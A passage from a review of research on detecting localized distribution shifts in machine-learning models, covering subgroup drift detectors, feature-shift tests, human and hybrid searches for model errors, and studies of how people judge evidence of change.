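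The general and targeted updates clearly helped the people whom the shift had hurt, and the employment update probably did too. The targeted update has the highest estimate in every column, but its interval always overlaps those of the other updates. The large differences in the last column are uncertain, since one of its intervals is 37 points wide. The researchers had also searched for a subgroup in which the general update did badly, so its poor result there was expected. Because they scored the models on the same held-out people, intervals for the differences between models would have been more informative.

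The other case study produced a more useful discovery. The researchers took a model trained on data from an academic hospital to predict whether patients with heart failure would return to hospital within 30 days, and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup with 41.8% of the patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits most strongly for both covariate shift and concept drift.

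The researchers reasoned that if one variable explains both types of shift, its definition may have changed. They checked how each hospital's data had been extracted and found that the two hospitals counted emergency visits differently. After they corrected this, SHIFT no longer detected a significant loss of accuracy from covariate shift in any subgroup. The paper does not give the corresponding result for concept drift, so the correction may have fixed only part of the problem.

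Neither subgroup was small, and a shift that affects 40% or 50% of the cases is not hard to notice. The case studies are therefore weak evidence that SHIFT can find a rare group in real data, though they are good evidence that it can point an investigator towards a fault.

### Watching many subgroups over time

A simpler approach is to list the subgroups in advance and check them all. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) presents DriftInspector, a program that does this. During training, it lists every combination of attribute values, such as "female, under 36, private sector", that covers at least a chosen share of the data. When labels arrive later, it compares the model's accuracy for each subgroup in a current window with that in a reference window. It divides the difference by its standard error and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 5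 for any subgroup.

With a minimum share of 1%, the program monitored 192,099 subgroups of a census data set and 26,597 subgroups of a collection of celebrity photographs. Giobergia and colleagues chose the threshold of 5 because it worked well in their experiments. It is close to the 5.15 that a Bonferroni correction for 192,099 tests would require.

To test DriftInspector, the researchers picked a subgroup at random and either flipped some of its labels (in the census data) or blurred its images (in the photographs). DriftInspector missed 14.6% of the shifts in the census data and 1.8% of those in the photographs, with few false alarms in either. The most accurate global detector, which tracks the model's overall error rate, missed 25.3% and 12.1% respectively. Most of the difference came from small subgroups, as expected from the dilution argument. Once the affected group held about 10%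 of the records, the global detectors did almost as well. Sample size probably explains some of the gap between the two data sets. A window of census data held only about 4,000 records, so the smallest subgroups had around 40 members, while the windows of photographs were four times as large.

When DriftInspector raises an alarm, it ranks subgroups, and the top entry is often not the group where the shift began. In one run, the researchers blurred photographs of young people with big lips, wavy hair and lipstick. That group came 17th, and many of the groups above it were subsets of it, defined by extra conditions such as heavy makeup or an oval face. A person reading such a list has to notice what its entries have in common. The test favoured DriftInspector, because the planted shifts followed the same kind of rule that it searches for.

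Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, avoid the long list by searching for one good rule. Their method, DiffSub, compares an outcome in two populations and looks for a subgroup in which the populations differ greatly, with three aims in balance:

size × difference in outcome − λ × dependence on other features

The size term keeps the method from choosing only a few extreme cases. The last term penalizes groups in which the outcome still varies with the members' other features, because the gap could then come from a different mix of members. DiffSub starts with soft boundaries, so a patient can partly belong to a group, and sharpens them until they form a rule such as "age between 36 and 63".

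In Xu and Vreeken's simulations, DiffSub recovered a known subgroup more accurately than the tree-based and standard subgroup methods they tested. On Covid-19 records from two New York hospitals, it picked out non-Black patients with diabetes but without hypertension or cerebrovascular disease, among whom far more men than women died. It also found a group of people for whom a simple income model was wrong 20% of the time and a more flexible model 3% of the time. For monitoring, DiffSub could compare last year's cases with this year's, although Xu and Vreeken did not test that use. They describe their results as hypotheses that need outside validation or domain expertise.

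### Finding the features that shifted

An engineer may care more about which columns changed than about which cases did, especially if a broken sensor is a possible cause. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) considers an attacker who takes over a sensor and replays its readings from the day before. Testing each column separately finds nothing, as with the swapped clinic codes earlier. The paper's method tests whether each sensor's readings have kept the same distribution *given the readings of all the others*, so it can detect the replayed readings because they no longer fit those from the other sensors.

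In simulations with 25 sensors, the method detected the attack and identified the right sensor 96% of the time when the sensors were fairly closely related, but 13% of the time when they were almost unrelated. Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests of each sensor found almost none of the attacks, however closely the sensors were related.

The method did much worse on real measurements. Kulinski and colleagues used household energy data, gas-sensor readings and daily Covid-19 deaths in ten US states, all of which change over time without any attack. With its usual threshold, the method raised an alarm in every comparison. When they recalibrated the threshold to allow for natural change, it detected 9% of the attacks in the energy data, 2% in the gas data and none in the Covid-19 data. After they shuffled the records, which removes the change over time, the recalibrated method detected 96%, 100%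 and 83%. A more flexible statistical model raised detection in the unshuffled energy data to 63%, but identified the right sensor only 4% of the time.

This is the best evidence in this literature for Olson and colleagues' claim. The algorithm could find a local change when the data was otherwise stable, but missed it when other changes were happening too. Kulinski and colleagues say it may sometimes be impossible to tell a harmless shift from a hostile one without further assumptions. A person looking at the same readings would need those assumptions too.

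A feature can also shift without doing any harm. The test developed by Kulinski and colleagues was one of the three that flagged an irrelevant variable in the SHIFT simulation, as one would expect of a test that ignores the model's predictions. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look only for features whose relation to the outcome has changed. Their method keeps the old model fixed and learns a correction to it from new labelled cases:

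corrected prediction = old prediction + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …

A penalty on the size of the coefficients δ pushes most of them to zero, and the shift may lie in the features whose coefficients stay non-zero. One version adds a decoy for each feature, with the same correlations as the original but no link of its own to the outcome. It discards features that do no better than their decoys, which limits the share of selected features that are false positives.

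The method needs relatively few new cases because it estimates only the correction, not a whole new model. It works well only if a few features account for most of the change. Lyu and colleagues tested it on data in which they had altered known features, and it was much more accurate than earlier methods. On real records, it found that respiratory failure had become a weaker predictor of Covid-19 hospitalization after the Omicron variant arrived, which agrees with the medical literature.

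### Finding a shift without labels

Most of the methods above that judge a model's performance need the true outcomes of current cases. The method in *Unsupervised Domain Shift Detection with Interpretable Subspace Attribution* (Springer and Laio, 2026) needs only the inputs. It pools the old and new data sets and looks at each record's nearest neighbours. If the data sets are equally large and have the same distribution, about half of a record's neighbours should come from each. If 45 of a new record's 50 nearest neighbours are also new, cases of that kind have probably become more common. The method repeats the count for neighbourhoods of many sizes and keeps the most surprising result. It removes surplus records until the remaining data sets match, then looks for the features that best distinguish the removed records.

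Springer and Laio hid a small group in 50,000 records with 20 features, five of which distinguished the group. With 100 to 150 hidden records, the results varied a lot from run to run. With 250, their method removed about 90% as many records as were hidden and usually identified the right five features. A domain classifier did poorly. The 400 records it rated as most typical of the new data included few of the hidden ones. Domain classifiers did well on the retinal images, though, so no single method seems to be best for every kind of shift.

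Springer and Laio also compared groups of electrocardiograms from healthy people, using 782 features of each recording. The groups were matched for age and sex but recorded with different mixes of devices. The method detected the difference and picked out features associated with the devices. The researchers had put the groups together themselves, so they knew what had caused the shift before they ran the method.

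*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for naturally occurring shifts by examining whether one week of a self-driving car's road tests is comparable to another. A neural network compresses each traffic scenario into 64 numbers, and a domain classifier tries to tell the weeks apart. If the classifier does slightly better than chance, the method looks for neighbourhoods where it consistently favours one week. If it does much better than chance, the method reports a global shift and does not try to locate it.

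The classifier told different weeks in one region apart with 53.3% accuracy, and different regions in one week with 66.5% accuracy. The method marked four areas of the data where the weeks differed. The researchers interpreted these differences as more U-turns on the test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary changes to a road that made the car slow down. They reweighted the first week's scenarios to match the mix in each of two later weeks, which brought their estimates of how often passengers would be uncomfortable to within 1% of the measured rates. This is some evidence that the areas captured a real difference.

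However, the areas depended heavily on how many numbers the network compressed each scenario into. With 10 numbers, the method marked scattered areas that barely overlapped the original ones. With 128, it found no local areas, although the overall test still detected a shift. The team could not check any of these maps against a known answer, and an engineer who had started with 128 numbers would have concluded that the shift was not localized.

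Olson and colleagues were particularly concerned about several localized shifts happening at once. Some methods can in principle handle this. Springer and Laio treat each cluster of surplus records separately, and Lu and colleagues marked several areas in one comparison. DiffSub returns one subgroup and has to run again to find the next. But the experiments described above that planted shifts in subgroups changed only one subgroup at a time, so there is still little evidence about how well software separates several simultaneous shifts.

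### What people still supply

People first have to decide how small a group, and how small a harm, the software may ignore. In SHIFT, a domain expert sets these limits, ε and τ, before the analysis. DriftInspector needs a minimum group share and an alarm threshold. Choosing ε is partly a statistical matter, since the SHIFT paper recommends groups of at least 100 cases, but it is also a judgment about whom to protect. At the 5% used in both of the paper's case studies, SHIFT would by design ignore a group like the 2% subgroup in the earlier example, however badly the model performed on it. A hospital could set these numbers once, in a written policy, and revisit them when it starts using the model for something else.

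Someone also has to choose the variables. The SHIFT researchers sorted 34 columns into five categories, DriftInspector needs attributes that people can read, and Lu and colleagues had to pick the number 64. A team can make most of these choices in advance and reuse them for years, but it can't choose an attribute that nobody records. If a clinic's new camera causes the shift and no column records which camera took each picture, software can at best mark a group of odd-looking images, and a person has to think of the camera as a possible cause.

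The software also needs information about which changes are normal, and Kulinski and colleagues' results show how much this information matters. An expert can describe seasonal patterns and planned events in advance, as in the stored scenarios that Leest and colleagues proposed, but can't describe an event that nobody foresaw.

Finding a shift requires a continuing supply of labels, and whether a person has to provide them depends on the outcome being predicted. A hospital can tell from its records after 30 days whether a patient has returned. The SHIFT researchers also tested a classifier of toxic online comments, where people had to judge what counted as toxic.

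The same test shows how a machine can help with the next task, working out what a flagged region means. SHIFT compared comments that mentioned women with the rest and found a subgroup in which accuracy had dropped, but it represented each comment as 768 numbers that people can't interpret. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o and manual review to examine the affected comments, and concluded that they were more often about politics, society, race and identity. For tables, methods such as DriftInspector and DiffSub return a rule that already describes the group. But a team can't prepare the step of linking that description to an event in the world unless it expected the event.

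The model in the readmission study had trouble with patients who had made many emergency visits. The appendix gives a plausible clinical reason, that people use emergency departments for different reasons at a safety-net hospital than at an academic one. A team that stopped there might have retrained the model on a column that meant different things in the two hospitals. The researchers found the discrepancy because they went back to the extraction procedure, which was outside the data that SHIFT had analysed. Software with access to both hospitals' extraction procedures might have found it too.

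## Do people find problem regions that automated checks miss?

Olson and colleagues wrote that people are sometimes better than machines at finding problem areas, based on *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in which paid workers searched for a classifier's mistakes. The workers found many mistakes that routine checks had missed, but people did those checks too. No published experiment appears to have compared people with a modern shift detector on the same localized shift. In most later studies, software selects the regions to examine and people label or describe what it finds, though language models can now write some of the descriptions.

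### A game of finding errors

In the first version of the study, a 2011 workshop paper, Attenberg and colleagues describe a firm that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. A classifier scores each page. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, so the pages that the classifier misses are hard to find. If it misses 5% of hateful pages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, someone who checks pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one miss, and will also come across about 1,000 false alarms. Checkers can save time by reading the pages that the classifier scores with the least confidence, but they won't find its unknown unknowns there, because those are the errors it makes with high confidence.

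The researchers therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit the addresses of pages that the classifier would get wrong. They needed several attempts to design a game that worked. At first, players received one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had misjudged. Trusted reviewers had to confirm each error, which took a few minutes to a few hours, so players couldn't tell whether they were doing well.

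The researchers then showed players the classifier's verdict immediately. Players responded by submitting harmless pages that it had flagged as hateful, which were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. So the researchers split the game into two tasks, one for each kind of error, which let the system reject submissions of the wrong kind. They also tied payment to the classifier's confidence, so that a player now earned the full 50 cents for an error made with near certainty and less for one made with less confidence.

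For comparison, student interns checked a random sample of pages, with equal numbers from each range of confidence scores. The hate speech classifier was wrong on 9% of the pages they checked and 27% of the pages players submitted. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. Most of the errors that interns found were on pages the classifier had been unsure about.

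Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the players had found isolated oddities or whole regions where the classifier failed. They trained a new model on the players' finds to distinguish offensive pages the classifier had missed from harmless pages it had flagged. The model did well on finds left out of its training, so the errors followed patterns that a model could learn. A model trained on the interns' finds did less well, and neither model worked well on the other group's pages. The players had apparently reached parts of the web that the interns' sample had not.

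This is good evidence that the errors were systematic, but the payment scheme may have made them look more uniform than they were. A player who found one kind of page that the classifier got wrong could earn more by submitting similar pages. The test also can't show how many problem regions the players missed.

### Limits of the comparison

The two error rates cover different sets of pages. Players saw the classifier's output before deciding whether to submit a page, so the 27% leaves out pages they tried and dropped, while the interns' 9% includes every page they read. The figures therefore don't show that players found errors faster.

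The results do show that a directed search can find errors that a random sample is unlikely to contain. Attenberg and colleagues point out that if a classifier is good, checkers might need to read millions of its confident predictions to find one mistake. But both groups in the experiment were people, with no algorithm competing against them, and the experiment did not involve a shift.

The players could also search the whole web, which gave them information that the classifier lacked. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis argued that machines operate in a "closed world" of the data at hand, while people can think of cases that are missing from the data. He gave the example of a system for detecting misconduct in financial institutions. Its developers had records of past misconduct and asked financial analysts to come up with kinds that nobody had caught yet. Ipeirotis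 concluded that people "should always be part of machine learning solutions". But his argument is no reason to expect people to do better than an algorithm at comparing two data sets that are available to both.

The classifiers in the original game are now very old, and a current model would probably be harder to fool, but the game still works on newer kinds of model. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public challenge in 2020 in which participants looked for photographs that image classifiers would get wrong. The organizers used the 13,000 submissions to derive a set of typical failures and a new test set.

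### Searches that combine software and people

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) object in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* that *Beat the Machine* left the whole search to people. In their method, software searches for cases, and a person only has to give the correct label for each one it selects.

The program starts with all the cases that a model has confidently assigned to one class, such as all the photographs it has labelled "cat". It divides them into groups whose members have similar features and similar confidence scores. Then it has to decide which group to sample from next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and must find out which pays best while losing as little as possible. At each step, the program chooses the group i with the highest value of

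average reward from group i so far + bonus for uncertainty about group i

The reward is 1 if the person's label reveals an unknown unknown and 0 if it doesn't, minus a small penalty for the person's time. A group's bonus shrinks as the program samples it more, so the program samples every group at first and then concentrates on those where it keeps finding errors.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to tell cats from dogs using images in which all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. The model learned to rely on colour and confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The search program soon concentrated on a group of white chihuahuas and a group of brown dogs, and it took few samples from a group of white cats, which the model usually classified correctly.

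This experiment is closer to Olson and colleagues' problem than the web-page game is, because the new data contained kinds of dog that the training data lacked. It also included two simple methods that, like a shift detector, selected the images least similar to the training data. Both did worse than the search program, although it had no access to the training data. Some feedback from a person was more useful for finding the model's errors than a measure of how unusual each image was. However, the researchers simulated that person's answers with the data set's existing labels. Real people would make some mistakes, so Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest asking several people about the same case.

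The method also depends on errors clustering in certain regions and on the available features distinguishing those regions from the rest. Otherwise, the program can do no better than a blind search.

Even when both assumptions hold, the program can spend too long in one region. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that the best possible policy of this type kept returning nearly identical errors. Most of its first five finds in a set of pet photographs were tabby cats near a cage. A team that wants to understand a model's weaknesses learns little from a fifth tabby. Bansal and Weld therefore measure how well the known errors cover the data:

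coverage = sum over all cases x of (model's confidence in x) × (similarity of x to the nearest known error)

Finding the first error in a new region can raise this sum far more than finding another tabby, which adds little. On four data sets, a program that chose each case to increase coverage as much as possible scored higher on this measure than the bandit methods, as expected, since it was designed to maximize it. It scored well below a search given the locations of all the errors in advance. Coverage matters if several localized shifts happen at once, because a program that only counts errors may find one shift and keep searching there.

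Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, gave people a more creative task. Their software first derives short rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, such as that a film review is positive if it contains "best" but not "bad". A worker sees a review that meets the rule's conditions. If the review is negative, the worker reports the error. Otherwise, the worker tries to rewrite it to be negative while still meeting the conditions, for example by saying that the best thing about the film was the closing credits.

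Vandenhof and Law tested this on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, after deliberately removing part of the training data. Their method scored 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher than that of Lakkaraju and colleagues, based on the number of errors found with a deduction for the workers' effort. The rules helped a great deal with food reviews and text messages, but not much with film reviews, where they were often wrong. Using a bandit algorithm rather than chance to decide which rule a worker saw next made little difference.

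The workers did better partly because they could write new text, while the program they were compared with could only choose from existing cases. An invented review can expose a real weakness in a model, but it does not show that people have started to write such reviews, which is what someone monitoring for a shift needs to know.

People can also describe a type of error once and let software find more examples. In *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection*, Liu, Guerra and colleagues (2020) asked people to find patterns among a model's errors, then trained a second classifier on those patterns to look for more errors. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini argue that such patterns are hard to define for complex images, and that asking people to make up new cases is unrealistic because they can't produce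 a photograph as easily as a sentence.

Han and colleagues instead use people's descriptions of existing images. A model trained only on zebras, birds and trains may classify an aeroplane as a bird with 99.9% confidence. To find such errors, their program searches for the images most similar to each image in two ways, using the model's features and using the nouns in people's descriptions. A large disagreement between the two results suggests that the model has misclassified the image. The program adds the most suspicious images to the training data with correct labels, retrains the model and repeats the process. In the experiments, the descriptions came from a public collection with five captions for each photograph, so nobody had to write new ones.

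A newer method needs even less human input. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), software selects mistakes made by a toxic-comment classifier, and an annotator only confirms whether they belong to the same group, such as comments about one demographic. On several groups, the best selection methods achieved competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available group-membership labels.

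### The user study by Olson and colleagues

Olson and colleagues tested people on covariate shift itself. They used photographs of celebrities' faces because anyone can recognize a hat or a smile. The reference data were 5,000 training images, and the new data were 9,000 unshifted images and 1,000 shifted ones. The shift involved glasses, smiles and neckties in one task, and hats and facial hair in the other.

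Software did part of the work in every version of the tool. A neural network estimated the density ratio for each new image, and the tool showed participants a high ratio as a high "suspicion score". The researchers chose this detector after testing several on 80 artificial shifts in the same collection. It had about an 80% chance of ranking a shifted image above an unshifted one, while the methods that did not use density ratios did barely better than guessing.

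Participants used what the researchers call a side-by-side histogram to explain a high score. It shows similar faces in two columns, with training images on the left and new images on the right. Each column has five rows sorted by suspicion score, with the highest at the top. If many people on the right wear neckties and nobody on the left does, the participant can conclude that neckties are part of the shift.

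The study compared two ways of choosing which faces to show. In the nearest-neighbour workflow, participants picked one suspicious image from a ranked list and saw the faces most similar to it. In the cluster workflow, they chose one of ten suspicious groups formed by the software. The study tested each workflow with two measures of similarity, one from a standard image-recognition network and one from the density-ratio model, which made four versions of the tool.

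The 60 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, had an average age of 24, and only 11 had taken a class in artificial intelligence. Each participant used both workflows, one per task, but only one measure of similarity. They had 10 to 20 minutes per task and could name up to five attributes. The table gives the number of participants, out of 15, who found each shift. Precision is the share of a participant's answers that were correct, and recall is the share of the real shifts that the participant found, both averaged over participants.

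| Similarity measure and workflow | Glasses | Smiles | Neckties | Hats | Facial hair | Precision and recall, first task | Precision and recall, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, nearest neighbour | 4 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 6 | 0.42, 0.29 | 0.64, 0.67 |
| Standard network, cluster | 4 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 0.35, 0.27 | 0.49, 0.50 |
| Density ratio, nearest neighbour | 7 | 13 | 4 | 15 | 6 | 0.85, 0.53 | 0.70, 0.70 |
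| Density ratio, cluster | 11 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 2 | 0.48, 0.42 | 0.57, 0.57 |

The density-ratio model with the nearest-neighbour workflow worked best overall. Everyone who used it for the second task noticed the hats. In the first task, 14 of 15 participants found at least one shift, but only two found all three and four noticed the neckties. Across all versions, 58 of the 60 participants found hats, 15 found facial hair and 9 found neckties.

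Participants also named attributes that had not shifted. With the best version, they averaged about 0.5 wrong answers in the first task and 0.9 in the second. With the other versions, the averages ranged from 1.0 to 1.8.

The study is better evidence about the overall ranking of the four versions than about any single difference between them. Olson and colleagues made 30 comparisons, counting each attribute separately, and six were significant at the 5% level. They used one-tailed tests and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so one or two of those results could easily be due to chance. The precision figures also favour the nearest-neighbour workflow less consistently than they suggest. They report an advantage of 0.37 or more in the first task, but it was that large only with the density-ratio model and was 0.07 with the standard network.

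The results also don't show whether people were needed. Every group had the software's suspicion scores, and the study didn't test whether a program could name the shifts by itself. When a participant missed the neckties, the cause could have been inattention, a poor display or a detector that gave neckties low scores. Every data set contained a shift, and participants were asked for its sources on the answer form, so they didn't have to decide whether anything had changed. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine data without a shift, and that their data set was fairly small.

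An automatic alternative would have been easy to build because the collection labels every face for 40 attributes, including the ones in the study. A program using those labels could have compared how common each attribute was in the old and new images, and it would probably have found all five shifts. The participants were useful because the detector did not have the labels. It could flag suspicious faces but could not identify attributes such as hats.

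### Describing real groups of errors

Olson and colleagues knew the right answers because they had created the shifts. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied how well people describe errors that arise naturally. They used a model that detects objects in photographs and two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, that search for error slices, which are groups of similar images on which a model does badly. For comparison, they also included groups of randomly chosen errors.

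Fifteen computer science students each looked at 20 images from each of 12 groups and, for each group, described where they thought the model failed, such as in detecting broccoli on pizza. This gave 180 descriptions. Johnson and colleagues then looked for other photographs that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general.

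By this standard, 73% of descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for randomly chosen errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped people considerably, but about a quarter of their descriptions were still wrong.

Descriptions that seemed to fit well were no more likely to be correct than those that didn't. Participants said their descriptions matched about 13 of the 20 images in the algorithms' groups, compared with about 9 in the random groups. But within the algorithms' groups, the number of matches they reported had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct. When they reported at least 15 matches, 60% of descriptions were correct, about the same as the overall rate of 61%.

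Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms themselves cause this problem. The algorithms look for images that the model got wrong, so a group may contain all the failures on broccoli with pizza and few of the successes. A participant sees a clear pattern and a high error rate, although the model may do well on most photographs of broccoli with pizza. Checking the description on new images solves the problem, and one participant asked for a way to retrieve more images.

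People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants looked at each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups the algorithms found. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. If a company relies on one analyst to interpret a group, its conclusion may depend on which analyst it chose. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could collect several descriptions and discuss them, since people with different knowledge may notice different things.

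The participants were students, and an expert in the field might do better. But the study may overstate how well people handle rare groups. The researchers left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they could not find at least 15 matching photographs for each, and many of those descriptions were probably of unusual scenes.

### Language models as observers

Johnson and colleagues asked people to describe the groups partly because earlier software often produced nonsensical descriptions. Newer methods give this task to language models. *LADDER* (2024) uses one to identify the kinds of images a classifier gets wrong, without needing attribute labels. It outperformed earlier methods on six data sets.

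*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Apple that proposes possible failures and then checks them. A language model uses a description of the task to suggest conditions that could cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground or a bicycle at night. It also suggests conditions based on captions of the actual images. A second model, which can interpret both images and text, scores how well each object fits each condition, from 0 to 1. If a condition causes errors, the error rate should rise with the score.

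The system sorts the objects by score and fits a straight line to the errors within a sliding window. It keeps a condition if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, meaning that the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the score. This check should remove many of the language model's bad guesses. But taking the steepest of many lines makes chance findings more likely, especially if a window contains few objects. The researchers also tried a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation.

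On a benchmark of errors in object detection, the system achieved a precision of 0.73 among its top ten results, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. To build the benchmark, three senior researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 42 types, half for detection and half for the related task of segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual errors to the types. Finally, the team replaced all errors that fit none of the types with the correct answers, so that only errors of the types on the researchers' list remained.

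A system tested this way gets no credit for finding a type of failure that the three researchers overlooked. The benchmark measures how well software can reproduce a list made by experts, and the software does this fairly well. But the benchmark can't show whether people or software would find problems that the other misses.

Most of these methods also have the limitation Ipeirotis described, because they search a fixed set of images. *FailureAtlas* (2025) criticizes earlier work for this and proposes a way around it for text-to-image models. These models produce a picture for any prompt, so software can search new prompts for failures, much as the players of *Beat the Machine* searched the web. This approach can't find a shift affecting a hospital's risk model, because invented patients can't show how the real ones have changed.

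*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) automates a task very similar to the one in Olson and colleagues' user study. Weng-Keen Wong is an author of both papers. The program compares two collections of images and describes the differences in words. It does this in two ways. One uses a network that breaks each image down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. The program compares how strongly each feature responds in the two collections and reports the concepts with the largest differences. This works only for concepts the network has learned.

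The other way starts with a density ratio, as Olson and colleagues' 2021 tool does. The program selects the few images, usually fewer than ten, that are most typical of one collection and not the other. One model writes captions for them, and a language model summarizes what the captions have in common. Participants using the 2021 tool had to work out by eye what the images had in common.

To test the program on localized differences, Flora and colleagues built pairs of image collections that were almost the same. For example, both might contain photographs of dogs, but one included a few with surfboards and the other a few with motorcycles. The unusual images made up about 5% of a collection, and sometimes less than 1%. The researchers scored each description by how close its meaning was to the right answer, such as "surfboard". Across 90 pairs, the version based on concepts averaged 0.55,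 while an earlier program, VisDiff, averaged 0.30.

VisDiff captions a sample of images and uses a language model to compare the captions. If 5% of the images are unusual, a random sample of 20 contains only one on average, so the dilution that weakens global tests affects VisDiff too. Its scores tended to fall as the unusual images became rarer, while the new program's scores hardly changed.

A similarity score of 0.55 is hard to interpret because it doesn't measure how often the program named the right object. It also can't be compared with a recall of 0.53 for people looking at faces. But the result shows that software can describe a small local difference without a person looking at any images, which weakens the case for needing people to recognize what has changed, though a person still has to decide whether a difference involving surfboards matters.

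### No direct comparison yet

The available studies compare people with other people or programs with other programs, but not people with programs. Flora and colleagues tested their program against VisDiff and another automatic method. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* compared SHIFT only with other algorithms. Olson and colleagues' claim that people are sometimes better than machines at finding localized shifts is therefore largely untested, as is the opposite claim.

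Researchers could use the face images from the user study for a direct test. They could hide the attribute labels and give the same images to people working alone, to a program such as LatentDiff, and to people who can see the program's output. They would need to vary the size of the shift and include several shifts at once, since people are supposed to have an advantage in those conditions. They would also need some collections with no shift, because participants in the original study often named attributes that had not changed, and nobody knows how many they would have named if there had been no shift.

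## When do people fail to notice a shift?

The answer form in Olson and colleagues' study asked participants what had changed, which gave them good reason to think that something had. People who use a model every day get no such hint. In experiments, people often make mistakes by following a faulty model, and they misjudge evidence of change even when they know exactly how likely a change is. The best evidence in people's favour comes from a child-welfare hotline, where workers could look at a family's records themselves.

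Noticing a shift can mean recognizing that the model is wrong about one case, as when a nurse sees that a patient with a high sepsis score is plainly well. It can also mean recognizing that the model is wrong more often than it used to be, which requires remembering past cases and knowing how often the model usually errs.

If a model's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, someone who learns every outcome and records it accurately needs about 70 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the rise affects only a subgroup that makes up 2% of patients, a doctor has to see about 3,500 patients to meet 70 from that subgroup. Hardly anyone could keep such a tally in their head, though a program can do so easily if it receives the outcomes.

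### Reacting to signs of change

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) tested how people judge evidence of change when they know all the relevant probabilities. A computer drew balls from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance that the computer would switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. In the first experiment, 40 people each watched 18 sequences of ten balls and, after every ball, estimated the probability that the switch had happened. The screen showed the chance of a switch (2% to 20% per draw) and the mix of colours in the urns (60:40 to 90:10).

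Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the correct answer. Let p be the probability, before the draw, that the switch has already happened, and q the chance of a switch at each draw. Let d be how many times likelier a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red one. After a blue ball,

odds of a switch = d × [p + (1 − p)q] / [(1 − p)(1 − q)]

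If switches are frequent (20%) and the urns very different (90:10), a blue ball on the first draw means a 69% chance that the switch has happened. If switches are rare (2%) and the urns similar (60:40), a blue first ball means a 3% chance, and a switch becomes more likely than not only after seven blue balls in a row.

People allowed for this difference far too little. When switches were frequent and the evidence was clear, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 23 percentage points, but raised it by only 12. Estimates rose too slowly in 11 of the 12 conditions. In another experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once the chance of a switch passed 50%. With frequent switches and clear evidence, they waited on average until the chance was 90%. With rare switches and weak evidence, they predicted blue when it was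 only 11%.

Massey and Wu call this pattern system neglect. People respond mainly to the signal in front of them and attend too little to how reliable such signals are and how often things change. To rule out random error as the explanation, Massey and Wu ran a further experiment with 32 students. The correct answer was roughly 50% in every condition, and the pattern remained.

A well-established model that rarely shifts, and that staff judge by a few odd cases, resembles the condition with rare switches and weak evidence. System neglect predicts that staff will see shifts that have not happened in such a model, and that they will react slowly where data sources change often and the signs are clear. In the first experiment, participants were told after each sequence whether and when the switch had occurred, but this did not eliminate these errors. They improved early in the session but hardly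 at all later. Experienced analysts might do better than these participants, who were recruited from a university and judged coloured balls. However, analysts also have to guess the probabilities that the participants could read off the screen.

### Judging single cases after a shift

Most experiments on how people use a model's advice present cases similar to the model's training data. Two 2021 papers looked at shifted data instead. *You'd Better Stop!*, by Chiang and Yin, studied how people rely on models under covariate shift. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan expected people to be better than a model at spotting mistakes on unfamiliar cases, and tested this on three tasks with 1,296 online workers each.

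Two of the tasks used court records. In one, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in the other, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The researchers trained the models only on older defendants, then included younger ones (under 25 or 26, depending on the task) in the test. In the third task, participants read a short biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five. This model learned from longer biographies, and the shifted cases were under 281 characters. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten shifted cases. Some worked alone, while others saw explanations of the model during training or its predictions during the test.

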